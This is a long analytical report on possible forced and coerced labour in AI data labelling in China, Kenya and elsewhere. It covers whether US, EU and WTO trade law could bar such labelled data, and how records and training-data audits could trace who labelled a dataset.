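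Xia Bingqing, a researcher at East China Normal University, described a student who lived in a dormitory for her labelling internship and was not allowed to go home for six months. In 2021, a school in Zhejiang ended its labelling programme after students objected to the low pay and long hours.

Nobody knows how many students had no choice. Another business owner guessed that interns made up 20 to 30 per cent of China's labellers, and Zhou and Chen put the total workforce in the hundreds of thousands. That would mean at least tens of thousands of interns, including those who volunteered.

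### The internship rules and later practice

In January 2022 China's Ministry of Education told employers to pay interns at least the minimum wage. It also banned schools from taking commissions and from making students do "simple, repetitive work", which describes much data labelling. Baidu's centre in Jiuquan opened that March, so the reported threat to withhold qualifications came after the new rules. Lucy earned about 80 per cent of the local minimum wage. Paying her the full minimum would have met the pay rule, but she still could not have refused the work.

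Students still do this work, though recent reports describe recruitment more than compulsion. *万人入行,大山里的标注正“火热*, by 赵 and 陈, reports that Guizhou had more than 10,000 labellers by December 2025 and includes an interview with an animation student hired after a company gave a talk on her campus. Friday Harbor's *East Data, West Computing, and Descending Labor* (2026), a column from a University of Washington mapping laboratory, calls vocational education a way to turn national AI strategy into "a local labor pipeline". Neither source describes threats, but Chinese newspapers tend to interview satisfied recruits, and a report of a campus talk would read much the same whether the placement that followed was compulsory or freely chosen.

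The economics of data labelling have changed since Lucy's internship. *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (母, 2026) quotes a company head in Jiangsu as saying that software can now replace about 85 per cent of manual labelling in mature fields such as driving, and that net margins on routine work have fallen to between 3 and 5 per cent. One firm in Xuzhou went from more than 100 workers to just over 20 full-time staff in about a year. Another executive said that work was moving to smaller cities, with some of it now going to mothers at home and to university students doing casual jobs.

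This could reduce or increase coercion. With fewer routine tasks, schools have fewer places to send a class. But a company that makes 3 yuan on every 100 has a strong reason to prefer interns, because it does not have to pay their social insurance, and the students who remain may have less bargaining power.

### Contract workers in Kenya

Some outsourcing firms that label data also moderate content for social media companies. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and companies can use their decisions to train software that does the same job. Odongo's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* describes people at Sama, an outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi, as doing both labelling and moderation. The Kenyan cases are mostly about moderation, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling.

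*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama once supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African former Sama moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in a Kenyan court. His claims included forced labour and human trafficking, partly on the ground that Sama had recruited him without making clear what the job was. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya, but it did not decide whether anyone had coerced Motaung.

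Later complaints are broader. Thirty former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each, from Meta and Sama (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not "toe the line". More than 100 former workers are seeking redress over what they call exploitative conditions (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*). The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when Meta faced renewed pressure over moderators who say the job damaged their mental health (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

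Like Sama, the French outsourcing company Teleperformance faces accusations. In September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations served it with formal notice, alleging that its Kenyan subsidiary does not respect its employees' fundamental rights.

Most of these allegations, if true, would establish that the workplace was dangerous and badly run, but would not by themselves establish forced labour. The work can cause psychological injury whether or not workers are free to quit. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) reports low pay among Kenyans who train AI models, but workers can be poorly paid whether or not they are free to quit.

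The threat of dismissal is harder to classify, because forced labour normally involves stopping people from leaving a job rather than threatening to end it. Dismissal becomes a penalty in the relevant sense when it brings a further loss. A Kenyan who loses a moderation job has to look for another, but a migrant may also lose the right to stay in the country.

Deception can also support a finding of forced labour. People who accept an office job and then learn that they must watch killings all day did not agree to that work, which meets the first part of the definition. A court would still have to ask what kept them in the job once they knew. Motaung's claim is stronger on this point than a complaint about pay, because he had moved from another country for the job. It is still one man's allegation, and evidence that he was threatened would not show that his Kenyan colleagues were also coerced.

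One advantage of the Kenyan evidence is that workers there can sue, organise and talk to reporters, though some use pseudonyms. If coercion is common in Nairobi's labelling offices, lawyers and unions have a fair chance of finding it.

### Captive workers with computers

Other groups do computer work, not necessarily labelling, in conditions that are clearly forced labour or close to it. Their cases show that people can be coerced to work at a screen as well as in a factory. A buyer who sees only an account number could not tell these workers from ordinary freelancers.

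The best precedent is from a Chinese labour camp. In 2011 the Guardian published an interview with a former prisoner who said that guards had made inmates play online games for long shifts to earn virtual currency, which the guards then sold for real money. He said they beat him when he missed his quota. If his account is accurate, this was clearly forced labour, and the players who bought the currency did not know where it came from. The same set-up would need little change to produce labelled images. But this is one man's account, it concerns games rather than data labelling, and it long predates the current demand for training data.

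North Korea sends IT workers abroad, and many of them take remote jobs under false identities. The state has the same hold over them as over the factory workers it sends abroad. Routine labelling at a few cents an item would be a poor use of a trained programmer, but expert labelling pays far better. 母 reports a job marking up engineering drawings at 100 yuan an item, and monthly pay of up to 50,000 yuan for the most skilled labellers. North Korean workers would have more reason to seek this work, and a platform that checks only test scores and a bank account might let them in. An investigator would need login records, payment trails or a defector's testimony to connect them to a dataset.

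Criminal groups in South-East Asia hold trafficked workers in compounds and force them to run online frauds. The US State Department says that China has not investigated the Chinese organisations behind many of these operations. The workers have computers and often speak several languages, so they could also be made to label data. However, an operator who makes thousands of dollars from a single fraud victim has little reason to switch to labelling. Labelling would make more sense as a sideline for workers who are bad at fraud, but that is only a guess.

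### Relocated villagers

Chinese officials also use data labelling to create jobs for poor people the state has relocated. This is the closest parallel in data labelling to the labour transfers described earlier, though it does not necessarily involve coercion.

In Tongren, a city in Guizhou, 12 labelling companies employ more than 1,000 people resettled from mountain villages, according to a report in a provincial state newspaper, *铜仁千余名搬迁群众“数字工位”就业* (陈, 2026). One of the companies, in a settlement of more than 18,000 people, grew out of a project that Alibaba started with charities, and the district government approved it. A woman who had arrived eight years earlier without a trade learned to label street scenes in a month, and her income has since risen steadily, according to the report.

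Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* gives a less positive account of similar centres, based on five years of research. In one resettled community, the villagers had lost their land, and the local secretary kept repeating, "We have to keep people here." The community gave a large technology company free premises for three years. In return, the company promised jobs, with priority for women who had little schooling or small children.

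Orders fluctuated, and people quit when work ran out. In response, officials paid workers 50 yuan a day to attend training sessions, which were really just basic labelling drills. When orders fell sharply, eligible workers could get up to 500 yuan from anti-poverty funds. According to the essay, these payments suppressed the urge to quit.

Paying workers to stay is an inducement, and their leaving anyway is good evidence that they could. It would be different if officials threatened to take away the housing or basic benefits of a family whose member resigned. Local officials have that sort of power in a resettlement community, where the secretary may also be the labelling centre's legal representative. The essay gives no example of anyone using it. The villagers may have had little choice about moving, but that would not settle whether they were free to refuse the labelling work.

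### Xinjiang

Xinjiang has the same kind of industry. Sixth Tone lists it among the inland regions where technology companies own or closely control labelling centres, and Friday Harbor marks its capital, Urumqi, on a map of selected data-work sites. The most specific account is 科技日报's *新疆青年在家门口就能接触前沿AI技术* (2026), a short item in the state's science and technology newspaper. Its reporter visited Xinjiang Paige, a company that labels data for large language models and self-driving systems, on 2 November 2026. A young Uyghur man who had joined in May was leading the team that checks work on an Alibaba project. He said he was proud to work with advanced AI so close to home.

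The article is good evidence that Uyghurs in Xinjiang label data for a major Chinese technology company, but it does little to show whether they consent. An employee would have been unlikely to complain to a reporter on an organised press tour promoting ethnic unity. But nothing in the article suggests a labour transfer. The man worked near his home and had a supervisory job after less than six months.

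No public report appears to document data labelling by transferred workers or detainees in Xinjiang. This weakens the case for treating labelled data like cotton or polysilicon, for which researchers have company names, government notices and workers' own videos. The lack of reports would reassure buyers more if investigators had looked hard for coerced labellers, but most have looked at factories, which they can find in satellite images and trace through shipping records. A labelling office looks like any other office in satellite images, and labelled data leaves no customs records.

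There are also reasons to think coerced labelling would be less common than coerced factory work. Labelling usually requires workers who can read Chinese and use a computer, whereas the transfer programmes mainly recruit farmers. Technology companies also worry about leaks, according to Sixth Tone, so they might not want detainees handling their data. Neither reason is decisive. The woman in Tongren had no relevant skills and learned the job in a month, and a company that needs Uyghur speech transcribed has to use Uyghur speakers, just as Metroc had to find people who read Finnish.

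China's national plan for the data-labelling industry, published by the National Development and Reform Commission (2024) and other ministries, aims for growth of more than 20 per cent a year until 2027. The ministries sent it to every province as well as to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, which helps run labour transfers, so receiving the plan does not show that the Corps labels data.

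Kondi (2026), in *Hardwired Repression*, a study for the research group C4ADS, found a 2024 contract for a surveillance system at a vocational school that the Corps runs in Yanqi county. The system has 15 face-recognition terminals at canteens and building entrances, and when a student breaks a curfew, it sends out their photograph and details. The study covers data centres and surveillance, not labelling. But if a school like this one sent its students to label data, they would be under much worse pressure than the students in Jiuquan. They would risk more than a diploma by refusing, and they could not safely post a complaint on the mayor's message board.

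*Written Testimony of Dr. Adrian Zenz* (2024) argues that any company with business ties to Xinjiang must be considered at risk, and that divestment is the only ethical response. On that view, Alibaba should stop using Xinjiang Paige without waiting for proof about its workers. This is a reasonable position on risk, given that Uyghurs who refuse state-assigned work have been detained, but it does not show that Xinjiang Paige's employees are forced labourers, and there is no evidence that they are.

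Better evidence could come from the same kinds of sources as the evidence on factories. The US task force kept Camel on its list partly because of a county's online post about a handover of workers, and a similar post naming a labelling company would be a strong lead. The US Department of Labor's *Against Their Will* describes a factory in Fujian where Uyghur workers lived behind an iron gate, police escorted them back to their dormitories, and local officers had taken their identity papers. Signs of such controls at a labelling company would also be a strong lead. An investigator could look for a dormitory attached to a labelling centre, a police roll call after the shift, or a recruitment notice that sets a quota of villagers for each township.

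## Whether a ban on goods reaches labelled data

Suppose an investigator can prove that students at a Chinese vocational school had to outline the pedestrians in a million street photographs or they would not graduate. If they had sewn shirts under the same threat, Section 307 would keep the shirts out of the United States. Whether it would keep the labels out depends largely on how they arrive. An American company could receive them as a file or on a hard drive. A foreign developer could train a model on them and sell access to it online, or a manufacturer could install the model in a dashboard camera and ship the camera.

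No court appears to have decided any of these cases under a forced-labour ban. The table gives the most likely answers under US and EU law.

| How the labels arrive | Section 307 | EU Forced Labour Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| As a file | Probably not covered | Unclear; a ready-made dataset is more likely to count than a labelling service |
| On a hard drive | Probably covered | Probably covered |
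| Through a model offered online | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Through a model inside a device | The device is covered, but its link to the labels is untested | The same, though the wording is wider |

### A file sent over the internet

Section 307, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Convict-made goods; importation prohibited*, denies banned goods "entry at any of the ports" and also prohibits "the importation thereof". Entry is the procedure in which an importer declares goods and customs officers decide whether to admit them. Since nobody declares files to customs, the ban could apply to a file only through the wider word "importation", and only if it counts as "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise".

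Customs officials once interpreted import law in a way that could extend a ban on goods to labelled data. In 1998 a Pittsburgh company asked whether it would owe duty on software it planned to buy from programmers in Eastern Europe or India and receive online. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Internet; Importation; General Note 16(b), HTSUS* (1998) held that the software was merchandise and that sending it over the internet counted as importing it. The company still owed no duty and did not have to declare the software, because the tariff schedule exempts "telecommunications transmissions".

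The exemption describes these transmissions as "not goods subject to the provisions of the tariff schedule". That could mean either that they are not goods or that they are goods to which the schedule does not apply. The Court of International Trade preferred the second reading in a 2006 case. An earlier customs ruling, about a newspaper that a publisher wanted to send from Mongolia to South Dakota as a computer file, is also compatible with that reading. In that ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection cited a 1981 decision that the agency had no legitimate interest in such transmissions as "sources of revenue or statistics", which does not rule out an interest in banning some of them. Under the second reading, Section 307 could make importing the students' file unlawful, even though no officer would have a chance to stop it.

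The Federal Circuit's *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015) makes that view hard to defend. The case concerned clear plastic teeth aligners, but the work was much like outsourced labelling. In the United States, ClearCorrect scanned models of a patient's teeth and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan. Staff there digitally moved each tooth to its final position, created a digital model for each step, and sent the digital models back. The American company then 3D-printed them and moulded the aligners.

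A competitor, Align Technology, complained to the US International Trade Commission (USITC) that the digital models infringed its patents. Section 337 of the Tariff Act lets the commission act against imported "articles" that infringe, and the commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the models. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision 2–1, holding that "articles" are "material things".

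The majority relied partly on dictionaries from when Congress wrote the law. It also noted that officials enforce the Act by seizing articles and refusing them at ports, which they cannot do to a transmission. The 95 pages of tariff schedules that Congress passed in 1930, it added, list only physical things. Judge Kathleen O'Malley wrote that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted a trade agency to regulate the internet.

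Judge Pauline Newman dissented. She argued that Congress could not have meant to exclude technologies not yet invented, and that another part of the Act defines an article as "any commodity". She also cited the 1998 customs ruling. The commission could enforce a ban, in her view, by ordering the American company to stop, since the company was subject to US law.

### How far ClearCorrect carries over

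The court was interpreting Section 337, so it did not decide what Section 307 means. But both sections come from the Tariff Act of 1930, and the majority cited the principle that a word should have the same meaning throughout an Act. The majority also concluded that "goods" and "merchandise" meant tangible things. "Wares" is the only one of Section 307's four nouns that it did not discuss, and it would be odd if that word alone covered files.

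Newman's point about enforcement is weaker for Section 307, because the trade commission can order a company to stop importing something, whereas CBP enforces the forced-labour ban mainly by holding or refusing goods at the border. An importer would challenge CBP in the Court of International Trade, whose decisions are appealed to the Federal Circuit. The majority there declined to read "articles" to cover files even though the trade commission had a workable remedy, so the same court is unlikely to do so for CBP, which lacks one.

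CBP's best argument would come from the general definition of merchandise in customs law, which covers "goods, wares, and chattels of every description". However, chattels are movable property, and the ClearCorrect majority treated movable things as material ones, which weighs against including data.

Later developments have not helped CBP. The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear ClearCorrect in 2016. In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Practical Law's *Expert Q&A on AI and Section 337 Investigations* (2025) concludes that this probably does not undermine ClearCorrect. One reason it gives is that the Federal Circuit still follows its older decisions, but the case it cites is from April 2024, before *Loper Bright*. A better reason is that the ClearCorrect majority rejected the agency's interpretation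 even when deference was the rule. If CBP now declared labelled data to be merchandise, a court would give that view less weight than it would have in 2015.

Garg and Fues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence at the Border*, apply ClearCorrect to AI. They include human-tagged data in their description of training data and conclude that such data is not a tangible article. Fues and Garg (2026), in *AI and Section 337 Investigations*, reach the same conclusion. They are also the experts in Practical Law's interview, so the three sources are not independent. All three concern patents and copyright. Still, Garg and Fues's reading follows closely from what the court said.

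### The same labels on a hard drive

The ClearCorrect majority distinguished transmissions from data on "a physical medium such as a compact disk or thumb drive". A hard drive is clearly an article, and CBP can hold it at a port. It is less clear whether the students made any part of it. The importer could argue that free workers built the drive in Thailand and that the students supplied only its contents. But if the importer paid $200,000 for a drive that costs $100 empty, CBP would probably win this argument, because the importer was buying the dataset, which the students produced.

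The 1997 version of the US tariff schedule, published by the USITC, also exempts "data with regard to any business, engineering or exploration operation" on tapes or other media. An importer could try to fit training data into that phrase and avoid declaring it. An exemption from the tariff schedule is not an exemption from Section 307, but a drive holding undeclared data could be harder for CBP to notice.

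In any case, the importer can avoid the problem by bringing in the photographs on a drive and downloading the labels separately. A million photographs of 2 megabytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a company might well ship on a drive. If the labels for each photograph take up a kilobyte, the labels for all million take up one gigabyte, which the vendor can send online in minutes. The trade commission once called it "anomalous" to be able to stop software on a disk but not the same software sent electronically.

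### A model offered online

If the foreign developer keeps the model on its own servers, American customers send it photographs and get answers back. Nothing resembling a product crosses the border, and Section 307 does not mention services. If customers instead download the model, they receive a file, and ClearCorrect is as much of an obstacle to banning that file as it was to banning the labels.

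An American developer that downloads the labels and trains the model in the United States is even safer from the ban. Section 307 covers only things made "in any foreign country", so it would not apply to the model even if the developer sold it on a disk. CBP can stop raw cotton at the border before an American mill spins it, but it has no equivalent opportunity to stop labelled data that is downloaded.

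### A camera with the model inside

The dashboard camera is an article, and it passes through customs. To exclude it, CBP would have to show that it was made "in part" with forced labour. A capacitor made with forced labour is still inside the server when the server reaches the port. The camera, however, may not contain any of the labels, because the developer uses them to adjust the numbers that make up the model and can then delete them.

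A 1994 decision of the Court of International Trade would help the importer, because it described Section 307 as covering only merchandise that "actually contains" components made with prohibited labour. CBP has sometimes gone further. A 2016 order that mentioned rayon fibre seemed to rest on salt from a forced-labour facility, according to a commentator quoted by International Trade Today (2020). Manufacturers used the salt to make a chemical, and the chemical to make a slurry that breaks down plant fibres. Like the labels, the salt was used early in production and was not a component of the finished product. CBP later removed rayon from the order, so this is a weak precedent, but it fits the wording of the statute, under which a ban depends on who produced the goods and not only on what is in them.

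The importer might also cite CBP's view, reported by the National Law Review, that loading an operating system onto a laptop does not change the laptop's country of origin. But that rule only concerns origin, and a product with one origin for customs purposes can still contain parts made elsewhere with forced labour.

If the salt argument were accepted for training data, the UFLPA's presumption would cover a very wide range of goods. It has no minimum share, so it would cover a camera whose model had learned from even one batch of labels made in Xinjiang, whether or not anyone had coerced the labellers. Phones and cars also contain models trained on data from many vendors, and few of their makers could trace it all. O'Malley's argument in ClearCorrect would then have some force, because courts are reluctant to find such a broad power in an old law unless Congress clearly granted it.

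The manufacturer could also easily avoid the ban by shipping the camera without the model and letting customers download it. Patent law can block a similar workaround. In *Suprema*, another 2015 case, the Federal Circuit let the trade commission act against imported fingerprint scanners that infringed a patent only after an American company added software. But that ruling depended on a rule against inducing others to infringe patents, and Section 307 has no such rule.

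### The case for changing the law

In *Updating human rights law necessary to combat "digital forced labor"*, written for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Quinn (2024) argues that Section 307 and the UFLPA could "perhaps" cover intangible data, but that the United States needs a clear new law. She does not discuss ClearCorrect, a case that makes it doubtful that the existing laws cover data and so strengthens her argument for a new one.

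Quinn's proposed law would forbid anyone in the United States to use data derived from forced labour "or labor abuses" for any purpose. Because the law bans use, it would apply whether the data arrived as a file, on a drive or inside a camera. It would also apply to an American developer who trains a model in the United States. But "labor abuses" could include low pay, which would take the law far beyond forced labour. Her main example, research from 2022 on badly paid labellers, is evidence of poor conditions more than of coercion. Quinn accepts that enforcement would be difficult but thinks practical methods will follow once the rule exists. That may be too optimistic, given how hard it is to enforce the existing ban even on metal.

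### The EU Forced Labour Regulation

EU law gives labelled data a better chance of counting as a product. The Regulation applies to products that companies place or make available on the EU market, whether or not they pass through a port. Making a product available means any commercial supply for "distribution, consumption or use", whether or not the customer pays, according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation. This definition can cover downloads as well as physical goods.

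The Forced Labour Regulation defines a product as something that can be valued in money and can be the subject of a commercial transaction. It does not specify whether the product must be physical, so a court would have to decide whether labelled data qualifies. Other EU legislation is more explicit. A law on sustainable product design limits "product" to "any physical goods" (European Union, 2024), while the preamble to a directive on liability for defective products, which Lexaris reproduces, states that products can be intangible and gives AI systems as an example.

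The EU's highest court has used almost the same formula to define goods. In *The Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), it held that downloaded software could be "goods" under a law protecting sales agents if the customer paid for a permanent licence. On that reasoning, a vendor that sells a ready-made set of labelled street photographs could be supplying a product. If a developer sends its own photographs and pays the vendor to label them, the vendor is supplying a service, which the Regulation does not cover, even though the students might do the same work in both cases.

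There are also good arguments that labelled data is not a product. A list of labels is information, and a court could accept that software is a product without accepting that every file sold is one. The Regulation also lets authorities order companies to withdraw and dispose of products, which suggests that legislators were thinking of physical things. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the question, because they do not bind the courts.

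The Regulation is worded more broadly than Section 307, covering forced labour at any stage of production, including "working or processing related to a product" anywhere in its supply chain. Labelling photographs to teach the camera to recognise pedestrians fits those words fairly well, and the Commission would not have to show that the camera still contained the labels. The link would be weaker if the students had helped train a general model that a manufacturer later adapted for cameras. A model that customers only use online looks like a service, regardless of how its developer trained it.

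### World trade rules

A country that wants to ban labelled data also has to consider its World Trade Organization (WTO) obligations. The WTO's treaty on goods, GATT, has an exception for measures "relating to the products of prison labour". Its treaty on services, GATS, has no equivalent. If a ban on foreign labelling services broke a promise to open that market, the country would probably have to show that the ban was "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". This test is stricter because judges ask how much the measure contributes to its aim and whether a milder one would work.

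In practice, the treaties differ less than they appear to. The GATT exception mentions only prison labour, and neither the vocational students nor transferred workers in Xinjiang are prisoners. For most forced labour, a country would probably need GATT's own public-morals exception even to ban goods. WTO judges have interpreted that exception generously. In 2014 they accepted that the European Union could restrict seal products because of moral concerns about how seals are killed, though they objected to parts of the scheme. The moral argument against forced labour is probably at least as strong.

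The country would also have to apply its rule equally to domestic and foreign suppliers. In 2005 WTO judges accepted that the United States could ban online gambling on moral grounds, but ruled against it because American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A ban on foreign data labelled under coercion would have the same weakness if developers could still use data that American workers had labelled under coercion. WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded dataset is a good or a service, so a government would be wise to prepare a defence under the WTO's treaties on both.

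A related WTO rule, under which members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, lapsed on 30 March 2026. Members had regularly renewed the promise since 1998, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), but ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to agree on another extension, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking a deal, backed by 164 members, to extend it to the end of 2030. The WTO's General Council met in October but made no decision, so the promise remained lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

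Some members are going ahead with a separate agreement to prohibit these duties among themselves, as Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* (2026) reports. In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of the agreement, while the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

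The promise concerned only duties, so its lapse does not affect whether a country may ban labelled data. The lapse could matter indirectly, because a government that charged duty on downloads would have to make companies declare what they receive and from whom, and it could then use those declarations to look for forced labour. The United States has shown no interest in doing this, since it wanted to extend the promise.

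### Voluntary work in a Finnish prison

The Finnish prisoners who label documents for Metroc seem to have chosen the work, but Section 307's separate ban on convict labour probably covers it anyway.

A customs ruling on a similar arrangement supports this reading. An American importer planned to have prisoners in Europe pack plastic beauty accessories made by free workers. The prisoners could refuse and would be paid. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Convict Labor; Packaging; 19 U.S.C. § 1307* (2002) still called the packing "indisputably a process effected by convict labor". The agency let the goods in only because packing did not change their "name, character or use" and so was not manufacturing. It did not discuss consent, but if consent had been enough to avoid the ban, it would not have needed to decide whether packing was manufacturing.

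Labelling is harder to dismiss as mere packing. The ruling cites old Supreme Court cases in which cleaning and grinding shells, or cleaning and coating corks, did not count as manufacture. Those workers improved existing things, whereas Metroc's prisoners write new answers, and the labelled documents are better for training software than the unlabelled ones. Section 307 also covers things that convicts "produced", a word the ruling did not analyse. A hard drive of the prisoners' labels would therefore probably be inadmissible. Anyone who knowingly brought it into the country could also face up to two years in prison under a separate criminal law, the U.S. Code's *Transportation or importation*, which exempts work by people on parole but not by volunteers in prison.

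This is also the only case where the GATT exception for prison labour clearly applies. If Metroc's work counted as a service, the United States would instead have to argue that paying willing prisoners to label documents offended public morals. That would be awkward because US prisons run work programmes too.

The prisoners' labels could still reach an American customer online, because the criminal law, like Section 307, covers only goods. As the law stands, CBP could probably stop a shipped drive containing labels that Finnish prisoners chose to make, but not labels that Chinese students made under threat if the file was sent online.

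## Proving who labelled a dataset and how they were treated

If CBP detained a hard drive of labelled street photographs on suspicion of forced labour, the importer would want to show who had labelled them and that those people could have refused the work, so that the drive would be released. Isotope testing can't trace a label, so the evidence has to come from records that vendors and others kept at the time, or from the workers.

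### The records a labelling job leaves

Labelling software can create much of the record automatically. When a worker outlines a pedestrian in a photograph, the program can save the photograph, the outline, the time, and the worker's account number and network address. Employers, banks and unions hold other records.

| Record | Who holds it | How someone could fake it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
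| Task log | Platform or vendor | Edit the entries or share an account | Which account made each label, and when |
| Worker's identity | Platform or vendor | Borrow, buy or forge documents | Whose documents opened the account |
| Place of work | Platform or vendor | Route the connection through another country | Where the worker appeared to be |
| Contract | Vendor and worker | Backdate it, or ignore its terms | What the worker agreed to on paper |
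| Payments | Vendor, bank or mobile-money company | Take part of the wage back in cash | How much money reached which account |
| Hours | Platform or vendor | Leave out meetings, corrections and waiting | How long the account was active |
| Subcontractors | Each company in the chain | Leave one out | Which companies had a formal role |
| Complaints | Vendor, union or labour inspector | Delete them, or frighten workers into silence | That someone raised a problem, and how the company responded |

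A record is harder to fake when an outsider holds the original. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* describes companies that recruit Kenyans through WhatsApp groups to label video, paying as little as 700 shillings (about $5.42) for a shift of up to 12 hours. The workers have no contracts, but the companies pay them through M-Pesa, a mobile-money service, which should have a record of each payment.

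Who receives the money also matters. Some Chinese vocational schools took a share of their interns' wages, so when a school is paid, investigators should ask what it could do to a student who stopped work.

CBP's check on quantities works for labels too. If a vendor lists 200 workers who each make 60 labels an hour for 160 hours a month, they can make 1.92 million labels a month. If the vendor delivered 3 million that month, unlisted people or software made more than a million of them.

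Contracts are weaker evidence. Global Fairness Initiative's *Informality Accountability and Labor Rights for Data Workers in East Africa* (2026) finds that companies often deliberately misclassify data workers as independent contractors. A contract that calls someone a freelancer who can stop at any time therefore does not show that they could actually stop.

Task logs may be more useful here, because they record when people left. In an ordinary labelling office, workers leave at different times. If 160 accounts stay active for a whole school term and then stop on the same afternoon, an investigator should ask what happened to anyone who tried to leave earlier. A voluntary internship could produce the same pattern, so the investigator would still have to talk to the students.

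China's 2024 draft rules for data labelling require companies to keep detailed records, mainly for security and censorship. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). When someone corrects a label, the labelling company must record the original worker, the corrector, both answers and both times. If more than 5 per cent of the safety-related labels break the rules, the company must discard the whole batch. The draft is good evidence that companies can trace labels to individual workers, but it does not cover pay, hours or consent. China issued a final version in April 2025, though CSET had not found its full text when it published the translation.

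American buyers also seem to check security more than labour conditions. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva found that Amazon screens the labelling vendors in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and non-disclosure agreements, but found no sign that it screens them for working conditions. Amazon, however, told SOMO that its labour standards apply to all suppliers.

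Silva used only public sources to identify at least 30 vendors that work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labelling services they used, so an outside investigator may not know whom to ask for the records in the table.

### Who is behind an account

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in accounts on labelling platforms. Workers in low-wage countries want accounts registered in Europe or North America because these pay more. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked a reporter posing as a Spanish resident to help him open an account on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. He planned to connect through a residential proxy, which would make him appear to be online from a home in Spain. Outlier sent a text message to the reporter's Spanish phone and then asked for photo identification, and the reporter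 stopped there.

Several Kenyans told AlgorithmWatch that they could get round Outlier's location checks this way. One said he worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the pay. These claims come from people looking for business, and some sellers are fraudsters. The reporters paid one $100 and received nothing. Outlier catches some of this activity, since another man complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts. The company says that every contributor passes an identity check and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud.

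None of these workers described coercion. They wanted the work and were trying to earn more from it. But someone who controlled trafficked workers could use the same method, and the log would still record a freelancer in Madrid.

Children have also got past identity checks. WIRED spoke to a worker who had joined the labelling platform Appen at 16 and said teenagers in Kenya signed up with their parents' documents. Another platform, Toloka, told WIRED that it asks users it finds suspicious for a photograph of themselves holding their identification. This matches a person to a document when the photograph is taken, but someone else could use the account later.

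Cryptography can help reveal changes to the log. The software can sign each label with a secret key, so anyone can later check that the label has not changed. If each entry also contains a hash (a short digest) of the previous one, altering an old label creates a mismatch with the hash in the next entry. But a vendor that holds all the keys can sign labels for workers who don't exist. Even if each worker has a separate key, someone else can use it.

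Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that if each human judgement carries a signature, a company can show that it used those judgements correctly in a computation without revealing them. This could let a developer keep its labels secret while an inspector checks how it used them.

### Linking a dataset to a model

An inspector also needs to know which labels trained a particular model, because a developer could hand over a faultless dataset and withhold the one it bought from a suspect vendor.

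Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early method for language models. The developer gives a trusted inspector its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. Models predict text unusually well just after they have trained on it, so the inspector calculates a memorisation score for each example:

score = average error on text kept out of training − error on the example.

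The score should jump in the first copy saved after the model saw that example. If it doesn't, the developer may not have used the data it declared. The inspector could run these tests on a 1 per cent sample of the data, using about 1.3 per cent of the computing power that the original training took.

The test is much worse at finding hidden data, because the inspector cannot score undisclosed examples. Choi and colleagues could detect large additions by looking for unusual changes in the model and repeating parts of its training, but they would miss a modest addition in a few places. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train chatbots on human rankings of answers.

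Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address hidden data by keeping a record during training. At every update, their system adds fingerprints of the data and the model to a signed chain. It then repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. If each update has an independent 1 per cent chance of being checked, a developer who hides data in 100 updates has about a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection, which falls below 1 per cent for 500 updates.

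Liu and Sharma tested models with up to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. In their main test at that size, the system slowed training by at most 19 per cent. The practical version assumes that a developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, which is a strong assumption if the developer has something to hide. The system also has to run from the start, so it cannot settle disputes about older models.

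Zero-knowledge proofs offer more secrecy, because they prove mathematically that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses them to show, without revealing the data, that a developer trained a model on an approved dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to a dataset and a model and later answers an auditor's questions about them. An auditor could learn what share of the labels came from a certain vendor, provided the dataset recorded the vendors truthfully.

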